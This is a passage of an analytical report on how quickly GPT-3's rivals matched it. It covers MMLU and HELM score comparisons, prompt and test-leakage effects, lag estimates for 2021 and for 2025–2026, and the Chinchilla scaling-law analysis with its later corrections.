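Those exams are MMLU, the 57-subject multiple-choice test that DeepMind also used. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the test and reported results for four sizes of GPT-3. The largest averaged 43.9%, ranging from 36.7% in science and mathematics to 50.4% in the social sciences. The other three scored 25 or 26%, no better than guessing. MMLU was therefore a demanding test for a rival, because even a quite large model could score at chance.

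Other laboratories later ran the test themselves. OpenCodePapers' *Multi-task Language Understanding on MMLU*, a collection of published results, includes scores from Google's *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022) and the financial company Bloomberg's *BloombergGPT* (2023). All the scores below are for prompts with five examples:

| Model | Score (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion) | 60.0 | DeepMind |
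| GLM-130B | 44.8 | Tsinghua |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 43.9 | MMLU's creators |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 39.7 | Google |
| BLOOM (176 billion) | 39.1 | Bloomberg |
| OPT (66 billion) | 36 | Bloomberg |
| BLOOM (176 billion) | 32.1 | Tsinghua |

(The two Tsinghua scores follow from the leads that GLM-130B's developers reported, 0.9 points over GPT-3 and 12.7 over BLOOM.)

BLOOM's score differs by seven points between two laboratories, and GPT-3's by four. Whether BLOOM appears to have caught up therefore depends on which scores are compared. Bloomberg's 39.1 for BLOOM nearly matches Google's 39.7 for GPT-3, but Tsinghua's score for BLOOM is almost 12 points below the original score for GPT-3. GLM-130B's 0.9-point lead over GPT-3 is too small to be meaningful given these differences. Gopher leads by at least 16 points whichever GPT-3 score is used, so differences between laboratories are unlikely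 to explain its lead.

HELM also included MMLU, where OPT-175B did poorly, scoring about ten points below the best open model. The prompt probably caused some of that gap.

### How the question changes the score

As Gopher's reading results showed, a multiple-choice score depends on whether the model chooses a letter from a list or rates each answer separately by its probability. The second method has a variant that corrects for answers that are likely in any context. Liang and colleagues tried all three on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions:

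| Method | OPT-175B (%) | Anthropic's 52-billion model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each answer separately | 44.6 | 44.4 |
| Rate separately, with correction | 58.6 | 55.8 |
| Choose a letter from a list | 30.9 | 69.6 |

The models score about the same with the first two methods, but Anthropic's scores nearly 40 points higher with the third. The gap is 11 points when each model is tested with the method that suits it best. The pattern is the same on MMLU, where five of the six models in this experiment did worst when they had to choose a letter, while Anthropic's did best that way.

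The choice of worked examples also affects scores. On one reading task, GPT-3 scored 37.6, 61.1 and 63.6 with three different sets of five examples. That is an extreme case, as the typical spread was under three points for 24 of the 28 models in this analysis, though GPT-3 was one of the four exceptions. The wording of the prompt can matter even more. One change cut BLOOM's accuracy on the same task from about 60% to 8.5%, while Anthropic's model reached 67.3% with the changed prompt.

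Test leakage is harder to detect. If the test questions were in a model's training text, it can score well by reproducing memorized answers, and most developers did not publish enough about their data for Stanford to check. In its GPT-J documentation, EleutherAI warned of leakage and noted that scores from different developers might not be comparable. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small models deliberately trained on test data. One scored 97.2% on a later HELM version of MMLU, where the best legitimate score was 80.9%.

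Leakage also undermines comparisons of how well models predict text. HELM found that GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT and BLOOM, which had all trained on text from the Pile, were the best at predicting samples from the Pile and two other collections. But none was among the three most accurate models on the core tasks. This is another reason to discount Jurassic-1 Jumbo's lead over GPT-3 at predicting such samples.

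A gap of two or three points on a single test is not evidence that one of these models was better. An average over many tests is more reliable, but only if the same team ran both models.

### Chinese and Korean models

HELM has no Chinese or Korean tasks, and adding some would have done little to show whether a model had caught up with GPT-3. YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model from the Russian company Yandex, won under a quarter of its comparisons on HELM, by far the worst result for a model of its size. Liang and colleagues suggest that this was because much of its training was in Russian. A Korean test would be as unfair to GPT-3 as HELM's English tests were to YaLM.

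Testing each model in its own language doesn't settle which is better, because a translated test may be easier or harder than the original. But two models can be compared indirectly by testing a bilingual model against each. GLM-130B was trained on 200 billion tokens each of Chinese and English, and was at about GPT-3's level in English. Tsinghua KEG reports that in Chinese it beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan by 24 points on seven zero-shot tests, with half the parameters. This suggests that Titan was not as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English, though the evidence is indirect and comes from a competitor. Naver's tests of HyperCLOVA don't allow this kind of comparison with GPT-3.

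### The target moved

OpenAI did not stand still while others copied its 2020 model. The model at the top of HELM, text-davinci-002, had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses, often guided by people's ratings. The table compares it with the best model from any other developer in HELM:

| Test | text-davinci-002 (%) | Best from another developer (%) |
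|---|---|---|
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Users' questions, from memory (Natural Questions) | 38.9 | 38.5 |
| Questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 62.0 | about 36 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 35.0 | 16 or less |
| Abstract reasoning puzzles in plain English | 65.1 | 29.4 |

Rivals had caught up at continuing text and recalling facts, which a model learns from ordinary training, but were still far behind at avoiding misconceptions and at reasoning. Instruction tuning may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's model, the only other large one with such training, came third with a tenth of Megatron-Turing NLG's parameters. OpenAI had not disclosed the size or training data of text-davinci-002, however, and training on code may also have helped, since OpenAI's model for writing computer code did even better on the mathematics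 problems, with 52.1%.

A company choosing a supplier in 2022 would compare rivals with the newer model and had little reason to care whether they equalled the davinci of 2020. Open weights appealed for a different reason, their lower cost. Rethink Priorities estimates that generating 150 million English words cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's API and $240 by running BLOOM independently, though running BLOOM required a skilled engineer.

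*HELM Lite*, Stanford CRFM's shorter successor to HELM, appeared in December 2023 and covered GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. It dropped the original GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Megatron-Turing NLG. The oldest OpenAI model it included was text-davinci-002.

### Verdicts by standard

The table compares each model with the 2020 version of GPT-3. "Customers" means that people outside the developer could use the model for their own products.

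| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Shared tests | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Yes | No, probably a sixth | Unknown | No |
| HyperCLOVA (204 billion) | Yes | Probably | Unknown | In Korean, probably with smaller versions |
| Yuan 1.0 | Yes | Nearly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | Yes | Yes | Level in AI21's tests, behind in HELM | Yes |
| Gopher | Yes | Yes | Ahead, by DeepMind's tests only | No |
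| Megatron-Turing NLG | Yes | Yes | Ahead, also in HELM | No |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | No | No, less than a third | Behind | Yes, for those content with a weaker model |
| OPT-175B | Yes | Yes | About level | No, research only |
| BLOOM | Yes | At least a third | Behind in English | Yes, for those able to run it |
| GLM-130B | Three-quarters | Yes | Level or slightly ahead | Mainly researchers |

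## Dates: how many months behind GPT-3 each rival was

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. According to Rethink Priorities, a better model existed seven months later, but researchers could not download the weights of an equally good one until 23 months after GPT-3's publication. The table gives three dates for each rival, where known. The numbers in brackets are months since GPT-3's publication, to the nearest half month.

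| Model | Training ended | Announcement or paper | Use by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | about October 2019 (−7) | May 2020 (0) | June 2020 by invitation (½), November 2021 without a waiting list (17½) |
| PanGu-α | by April 2021 | April 2021 (11) | No |
| HyperCLOVA (204 billion) | unknown | May 2021 (12) | February 2022, closed beta (about 20½), probably with smaller versions |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | about June 2021 (13) | August 2021 (14½) | August 2021 (14½) |
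| Yuan 1.0 | by October 2021 | October 2021 (16½) | unknown |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | unknown | October 2021 (16½), full paper January 2022 (20) | Selected testers only |
| Gopher | December 2020 (7) | December 2021 (18½) | No |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | after the paper | December 2021 (19) | unknown |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | January 2022 (20) | February 2022 (20) | February 2022 (20½) |
| PaLM | about November 2021 (18) | April 2022 (22) | Not in 2022 |
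| OPT-175B | about January 2022 (19) | May 2022 (23) | May 2022, researchers on request (23) |
| BLOOM | by July 2022 | July 2022 (25½) | July 2022 (25½) |
| GLM-130B | by August 2022 | August 2022 (26) | August 2022, on application (26) |

(PaLM is a dense Google model with 540 billion parameters. The training dates marked "about" are outside estimates.)

The first announced models of GPT-3's size, PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA, came 11 and 12 months after GPT-3. The first commercial rival in English, Jurassic-1, came after 14½ months, but developers still on OpenAI's waiting list could use it three months before they could use GPT-3.

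### Did Gopher take 7, 14 or 18 months?

Rethink Priorities took Gopher's date from its model card, a standard form in which developers describe a model. The card gives the "model date" as December 2020, which almost certainly means the end of training. Rae and colleagues write that the 38-day training run took place in November and December 2020, so it can't have ended before 9 December.

The trouble with the seven months is the other end of the interval. They run from the day OpenAI published its model to the month DeepMind finished training its own, and OpenAI had finished GPT-3 well before it published. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. The GPT-3 estimate assumes that training ended in October 2019 and that testing and writing took about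 three months. With the same event at both ends, the lag at least doubles:

| From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 published (May 2020) | Gopher trained (December 2020) | 7 |
| GPT-3 trained (October 2019) | Gopher trained (December 2020) | 14 |
| Earliest possible GPT-3 paper (January 2020) | Earliest possible Gopher paper (March 2021) | 14 |
| GPT-3 published (May 2020) | Gopher published (December 2021) | 18½ |

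The two 14-month figures aren't independent evidence, because both papers are assumed to have taken the same three months for testing and writing. The October 2019 date for the end of GPT-3's training is also a low-confidence guess. If training ended in January 2020 instead, the lag between the two models' training dates falls to 11 months.

Still, about 14 months is the best available estimate of how far DeepMind was behind OpenAI technically. Seven months is closer to how long DeepMind took to respond to GPT-3, though not exactly that, because it was already scaling up its language models before GPT-3 became public. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019, recalled that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

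Both laboratories seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held the paper back for months out of concern about advanced AI. The employee said the wait was tense because a competitor might have published first.

DeepMind's delay in announcing Gopher also misled the public about the order in which the models were finished. Huawei, Naver, AI21, Inspur, and Microsoft with NVIDIA all announced their models after Gopher was finished but before DeepMind disclosed it. Anyone following the news in the summer of 2021 would have concluded that OpenAI's nearest rivals were in Shenzhen, Seoul and Tel Aviv.

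### Announcements before finished models, and projects that started late

Announcements can also make a rival look faster than it was. Baidu published its paper on ERNIE 3.0 Titan while the model was still in training, so 19 months is too short for the finished product. Huawei's 11 months are for a model that had probably been trained on about 40 billion tokens. Naver's first outside users got access almost nine months after its announcement. Plans are even less reliable. EleutherAI hoped to finish a full-size open model by August 2021, about 15 months after GPT-3, but never trained it.

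A long lag doesn't have to mean that the work was slow. Meta's 23 months for OPT-175B divide roughly as follows, going by outside estimates of the project's length:

- 16½ months passed before the project began.
- Building and training the model took about two and a half months (78 days).
- Testing it and writing the paper took four months.

Meta produced a model of GPT-3's size less than three months after setting out to do so. Naver began between three and four months after the GPT-3 paper and announced its model eight or nine months later. Meta started a year after Naver, with better chips and more published advice, so the comparison doesn't show that its engineers were faster.

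Some of these models would probably have arrived without GPT-3's example. In the years before GPT-3, the compute used to train notable language models grew about sixfold a year. On that trend, a typical notable model would have matched GPT-3's compute in about October 2021, some 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. But unusually large models often used ten times as much compute as the trend, and one of those would have matched GPT-3 by July 2020. OpenAI was therefore far ahead of the typical developer but barely ahead of what could be expected from developers of unusually large models. Its rivals mostly announced their models 11 to 19 months after GPT-3, at about the time expected from the trend for typical models.

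### How far followers trailed in 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates of how far followers trail the leaders are mostly shorter. Many come from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

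This lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026. That average uses a lenient rule that counts an open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resampled sets of scores. If its estimated score must be strictly higher, the average is six months. The difference in ability was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

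Epoch AI found that Chinese developers trailed American ones by more, an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months in data that run to December 2025. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is largely a second measurement of the same followers, using a somewhat different rule for when one has caught up.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks, including two that are not public, and estimated each model's ability from which tasks it solved and how hard they were. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it was level with models only about two months old.

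The lag for that model differs fourfold depending on who picked the tests. Similarly, *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. In 2021 nearly all the evidence that a rival had matched GPT-3 came from the rival's own developers, so parity dates from that period deserve at least as much suspicion.

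The lag also depends on the skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts GLM-5.2, the best open model of June 2026, four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model in hacking, but overall it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

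Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the newest estimates, which are from autumn 2026. In September, open models were about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs, and in October the best of them, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking. These lags are longer than the spring average of four months, but they come from narrower tests, so it is unclear whether open models have fallen further behind overall.

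### Comparing these lags with GPT-3's

The recent estimates of four months can't be compared directly with Gopher's seven to judge how much has changed, because they count from one public release to another, while DeepMind never released Gopher and published nothing about it for a year. Nobody outside the laboratories can make the equivalent measurement for today's secret models. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may be too low because the leading companies don't always release their best models.

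OPT-175B's 23-month lag is more comparable to the open-weight figures, because Meta shared the weights and the model scored about the same as GPT-3 on tests. But this still compares an average with the time it took to match a single model. If someone had applied Epoch AI's daily method in 2022, counting every announced model, the lag would have been 23 months on the day before OPT-175B appeared, because the best open model was still worse than GPT-3. A day later, it would have dropped to between six and seven months, the time since Microsoft and NVIDIA had announced a model better than GPT-3. An average over many days falls between these highs and lows, so it is always shorter than the longest lag.

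GPT-4 is a fairer comparison, since it was also a single OpenAI model well ahead of its competitors. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and by Epoch AI's measure the first Chinese model passed it 14 months later, in May 2024. If GLM-130B was the first Chinese model to pass GPT-3, that took 26 months, so Chinese developers caught up with GPT-4 almost twice as fast.

The 26-month figure may be too high. It is based on a model whose English test scores outsiders could compare with GPT-3's. Yuan 1.0 appeared 16½ months after GPT-3 and used roughly as much training compute, but nobody has shown whether it was as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English. If it was, the wait for a rival to GPT-3 was only two or three months longer than the wait for a rival to GPT-4.

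## Scaling experiments: why these models were judged undertrained

In March 2022, two months before Meta published its replica of GPT-3, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that GPT-3 and most of its rivals were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. From more than 400 small training runs, they estimated that a model less than a third of GPT-3's size, trained on more than three times as much text, should have done better with the same compute. They then tested their conclusion by building Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size and beat it on nearly every test. Others later found mistakes in part of their analysis, but the main result has held up.

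### Three estimates of the best size

The 400 models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. DeepMind used them in three ways to estimate which model size gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

- **Training curves.** DeepMind trained each of a range of model sizes four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. It then picked 1,500 levels of compute and checked which run had the lowest loss at each.
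- **Fixed budgets.** DeepMind chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and spent each one on models of many sizes. Small models got a lot of text and large ones got little. Plotted against size, the losses form a valley, and the bottom of the valley is the best size for that budget.
- **A fitted formula.** DeepMind fitted one equation for the loss to the results of both experiments and calculated the best sizes from it.

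Each method shows how the best size N and the best number of tokens D grow with compute C:

| Method | Best size grows as | Best amount of text grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

With an exponent of 0.5, ten times the compute calls for a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. The ratio of tokens to parameters therefore stays constant as models grow, and is roughly 20 according to the first two methods. DeepMind repeated the fixed-budget experiment on other data and got exponents for model size of 0.50 on a public set of web pages and 0.53 on computer code.

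DeepMind also tested Kaplan's 2020 scaling law directly, at 10²¹ FLOP. The optimal model size for that budget was 4.68 billion parameters according to Kaplan's law and 2.86 billion according to DeepMind's training curves. DeepMind trained a model of about each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The comparison is clean, but GPT-3 used 300 times as much compute, and the gap between the two predicted sizes widens as budgets grow.

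### How far off the 2021 models were

At 20 tokens per parameter, the usual formula for compute becomes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so the best size is roughly the square root of C/120. The last column of the table applies this to GPT-3 and its dense rivals:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | Best size for that compute (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
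| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 | 51 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 178 | 300 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 | 52 |
| HyperCLOVA (82 billion, longer run) | 82 | 300 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 3.7 | 35 |
| PanGu-α | 207 | about 40 | 5.0 × 10²² | 0.2 | 20 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 245 | 180 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 0.7 | 47 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.1 | 65 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.5 | 85 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 | 70 |

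PanGu-α was ten times too large by this standard. EleutherAI used about as much compute to train GPT-NeoX-20B, which was nearly the right size.

Using more compute to train the models on more text could also have fixed the problem, but the amounts required are enormous. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needs around 4 trillion tokens, and one of Megatron-Turing's size about 11 trillion. OpenAI's whole collection held about 500 billion tokens. Even the 51-billion-parameter model in the table would have needed a trillion, so OpenAI would have had to gather more text, filter it less strictly or train on it twice.

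### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind estimated from its experiments that the best model size for Gopher's compute budget was 40 to 70 billion parameters. It chose 70 billion for Chinchilla, partly because a larger model needs less text for the same compute, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but is half as wide. DeepMind trained it on the same corpus, MassiveText, in a slightly different mix, with 1.2 passes through the web pages and 3.4 through Wikipedia.

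The table gives percentages of correct answers, with published scores for GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG where they exist:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0 | 67.6 | 43.9 | – |
| 62 varied tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4 | 65.1 | – | – |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 74.5 | 77.4 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 79.2 | 80.8 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
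| Ambiguous words (Winogrande) | 70.1 | 74.9 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| Physical know-how (PIQA) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 61.3 | 72.3 | 71.2 | – |
| Users' questions, from memory (Natural Questions) | 28.2 | 35.5 | 29.9 | – |

The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla's MMLU score as 67.5%. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 exam subjects and lost in four, including college mathematics, formal logic and econometrics. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023.

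Gopher had looked weaker than GPT-3 on trivia, but the two models may have been tested on different sets of questions. DeepMind then reported scores on the set OpenAI had used. Gopher was still ten points behind GPT-3, while Chinchilla was one point ahead. Training on more text therefore made up for Gopher's weakness at recalling facts, but Chinchilla used nearly twice as much compute as GPT-3 to gain that one-point lead.

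The comparison with Gopher isn't perfectly controlled. Chinchilla used 17% more compute by the usual formula. It was also trained with an improved version of the Adam training method and a precise 32-bit copy of each parameter, which Gopher had lacked. These two changes clearly lowered the loss when DeepMind tested them on a model with 680 million parameters. Some of Chinchilla's lead must come from them, but DeepMind didn't measure how much at full size. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put more weight on the exams than on tests of predicting text. Still, a lead of 7.6 points with a quarter of the parameters is large, and it at least shows that Gopher's performance didn't require 280 billion parameters.

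### The loss formula, worked for GPT-3

The fitted formula makes it possible to see what held a particular model back. It divides the loss into three parts:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since nobody can predict every next word. The N term is the shortfall from having a limited number of parameters, and the D term is the shortfall from limited text. For GPT-3:

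406.4 / (175 × 10⁹)^0.34 ≈ 0.06

410.7 / (300 × 10⁹)^0.28 ≈ 0.25

GPT-3's predicted loss is about 2.00. Its limited training text added four times as much to that loss as its limited size did. Doubling the number of parameters alone would have lowered the loss by about 0.013, and no increase in parameters alone could have lowered it by more than about 0.06. Doubling the text instead would have lowered it by about 0.044 for the same extra compute.

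The formula also gives the least compute needed to reach GPT-3's loss. With compute fixed, making the model 1% larger means training on 1% less text. The split is best when the gain from a slightly larger model equals the harm from less text, which happens when each shortfall multiplied by its exponent gives the same number. For a loss of 2.00, this means training a model of 15 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used.

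That estimate is too optimistic, because the constants in the formula are wrong.

### Errors in DeepMind's formula

Two of DeepMind's three methods led to about 20 tokens per parameter, but the third, a formula, gives about 70 at Chinchilla's compute. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI found the reason for this discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each run's model size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour.

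They first noticed that DeepMind had given an impossibly narrow range for the model-size exponent, between 0.454 and 0.455. Precision like that would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had a few hundred. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors then confirmed the cause. The program that fitted the formula had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the errors look so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. DeepMind had also rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the shortfall from limited text by about 13%.

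The corrected formula is

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

and it gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The table applies it to four English models. The last two columns give the least compute that could have reached the same predicted loss, with model and text in the best proportion:

| Model | Shortfall from size | Shortfall from text | Compute needed (FLOP) | Share of compute used |
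|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 1.9 × 10²³ | 61% |
| Gopher | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.04 | 0.14 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 34% |
| Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.08 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 100% |

GPT-3 looks less undertrained by this estimate than by the earlier one. Its limited training text still raised its loss more than its limited size did, but by about twice as much rather than four times. The model that would match its predicted loss with the least compute has 41 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, and would save about 40% of the compute rather than two-thirds. Megatron-Turing NLG looks the most undertrained. The compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 would have been enough to reach Megatron-Turing NLG's predicted loss.

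The percentages are rough because they are predictions for models much larger than any in the fit, and for DeepMind's text. The formula may also underestimate the loss of models trained on the fewest tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because their losses were far higher than the formula predicts, and nobody has explained why. PanGu-α, with 0.2, falls in the same range.

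Others have since checked DeepMind's work. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a new program that reads data from charts. Its developers used it on a DeepMind chart and got an exponent of about 0.50, with an uncertainty more than forty times the one DeepMind reported.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that for all 50 models in one of DeepMind's tables, the stated number of parameters differs from what the listed layers and widths imply, by up to 15.2%. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then tested deliberate distortions. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters but didn't make it depend on compute. Adding or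 subtracting a fixed number did make it depend on compute, because a fixed number changes a small model's count by a much larger percentage than a large model's.

The fixed-budget method also has a weakness, because it treats each valley of losses as a symmetrical parabola, which real valleys usually aren't. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this can bias the result even with perfect data. They estimate that when Meta used the method to plan Llama 3, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, it overstated the best amount of text by about 60%, which wasted 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million. That is small next to the waste in the table above, because even a sizeable mistake wastes little compute near the bottom of the valley, and the models of 2021 were far up its side.

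### Why the 2020 law was wrong

It took four years for anyone to explain fully why Kaplan and colleagues' careful study had reached the wrong conclusion. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind suspected that the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is, had skewed the scaling law. Developers usually lower it gradually over a training run, and the loss drops as they do. Kaplan and colleagues had planned nearly all their runs for 250,000 steps, or 131 billion tokens, and read off the losses for shorter training along the way. At those points the learning rate was still high, so the losses were worse than a run planned for that length would have given.

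It was a reasonable guess, and DeepMind did show that a badly matched schedule raises the loss. But it turned out not to be the main cause. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, rebuilt the 2020 experiment with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and corrected one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The table shows their results on a set of web pages:

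| Setup | Exponent for model size | Best size at Chinchilla's compute (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 | – |
| Counting the output layer | 0.71 | 787 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 292 |
| Learning rate lowered to fit each run | 0.57 | 183 |
| Settings tuned to model size, constant learning rate | 0.50 | 77 |

(The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for batch size. Porian and colleagues could reproduce the adjusted number as well.)

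The largest correction was to how Kaplan and colleagues counted model size and compute. They had left out the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, because their curves looked cleaner without them. They also left out the arithmetic of the output layer, which turns the last list of numbers into probabilities for 50,000 tokens. This hardly matters in a model of GPT-3's size, but the output layer was about 90% of the arithmetic in the smallest models of Porian and colleagues. Leaving it out makes small models look far smaller than they are and seem to use far less compute, so the best size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that fixed errors of this kind were the dangerous ones.

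Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 warmup steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which could be longer than a small model's entire ideal training run. Small models therefore needed extra text to finish the warmup, so larger models, whose runs extended past it, seemed to need hardly any more text than small ones. The batch size had a similar effect. With half a million tokens per batch, the smallest models would be updated only a few hundred times in their ideal run.

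Lowering the learning rate to fit each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the exponent in the last row of the table reached 0.50 without this step. Lowering the rate still produces a better model, so DeepMind's advice was good, though its explanation was mostly wrong.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached much the same conclusion, mostly by calculation. They used the Chinchilla formula to predict the exponent for models of the sizes used in 2020, counting parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had, and got 0.74 to 0.78. The 2020 study could therefore have arrived at roughly the law it published even if DeepMind's law were exactly true. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding tables.

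Unlike Porian and colleagues, Pearce and Song did not identify the warmup problem. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings for runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might have biased the result towards that ratio, though they give reasons to think the effect is small. Both groups agree that the mistakes were worst in small models. The effects all fade as models grow, but OpenAI would not have needed larger models to catch the mistakes, since Porian and colleagues did so at roughly the scale of the 2020 experiments.

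### Did the rivals follow the law or copy GPT-3?

It is common to blame the 2020 law for the oversized models of 2021. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) points out that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM had 1.7 and 1.44 tokens per parameter, close to what the law recommends, and infers that developers roughly followed it. One way to test this is to take GPT-3 as the starting point and scale it up as the law says:

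| Model | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Parameters: law / actual (billions) | Tokens: law / actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.6 | 250 / 280 | 340 / 300 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2.7 | 360 / 530 | 390 / 270 |
| PaLM | 8.0 | 800 / 540 | 530 / 780 |

Gopher roughly follows the scaling law. Megatron-Turing NLG is far larger than even that law implied, and it was trained on less text than GPT-3 when it needed more under the law. PaLM, from 2022, is smaller than the law predicted and was trained on more text.

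Copying explains the 2021 models' token counts better than the scaling law does. The law didn't imply that every model should get 300 billion tokens, yet OpenAI used that number for every size of GPT-3, DeepMind used it for every size of Gopher, and AI21 and later Naver adopted it too. Inspur trained its 13-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens but its 245-billion one on only 180 billion, which suggests the team was running out of computer time. Still, the law probably reassured anyone who wondered whether 300 billion tokens was enough for 530 billion parameters, because according to it large models need surprisingly little text.

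That makes it hard to estimate how much compute the mistake wasted. The same 2024 paper calculates that switching from Kaplan's law to DeepMind's reduces compute by a factor of 1.75 for models at GPT-2's scale and 4 for models at PaLM's. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also finds that the saving grows with scale, but it stays below tenfold over much of the range developers now use. Both calculations assume that developers had been following Kaplan's 2020 law, but the table suggests they followed it only loosely.

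### Cheap to train or cheap to run

These comparisons all measure efficiency by the loss a model reaches for a given amount of training compute. They leave out the compute needed to use the model. Running text through a dense model takes about a third as much compute as training on it. Once customers have put three times as many tokens through a model as it was trained on, running it has used about as much compute as training it did. For GPT-3, that is 900 billion tokens.

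The models of 2021 look worse when the computation needed to run them is counted. A 41-billion-parameter equivalent of GPT-3 would have needed less than a quarter of the arithmetic per word generated and fitted on far fewer chips. Chinchilla had the same advantage over Gopher.

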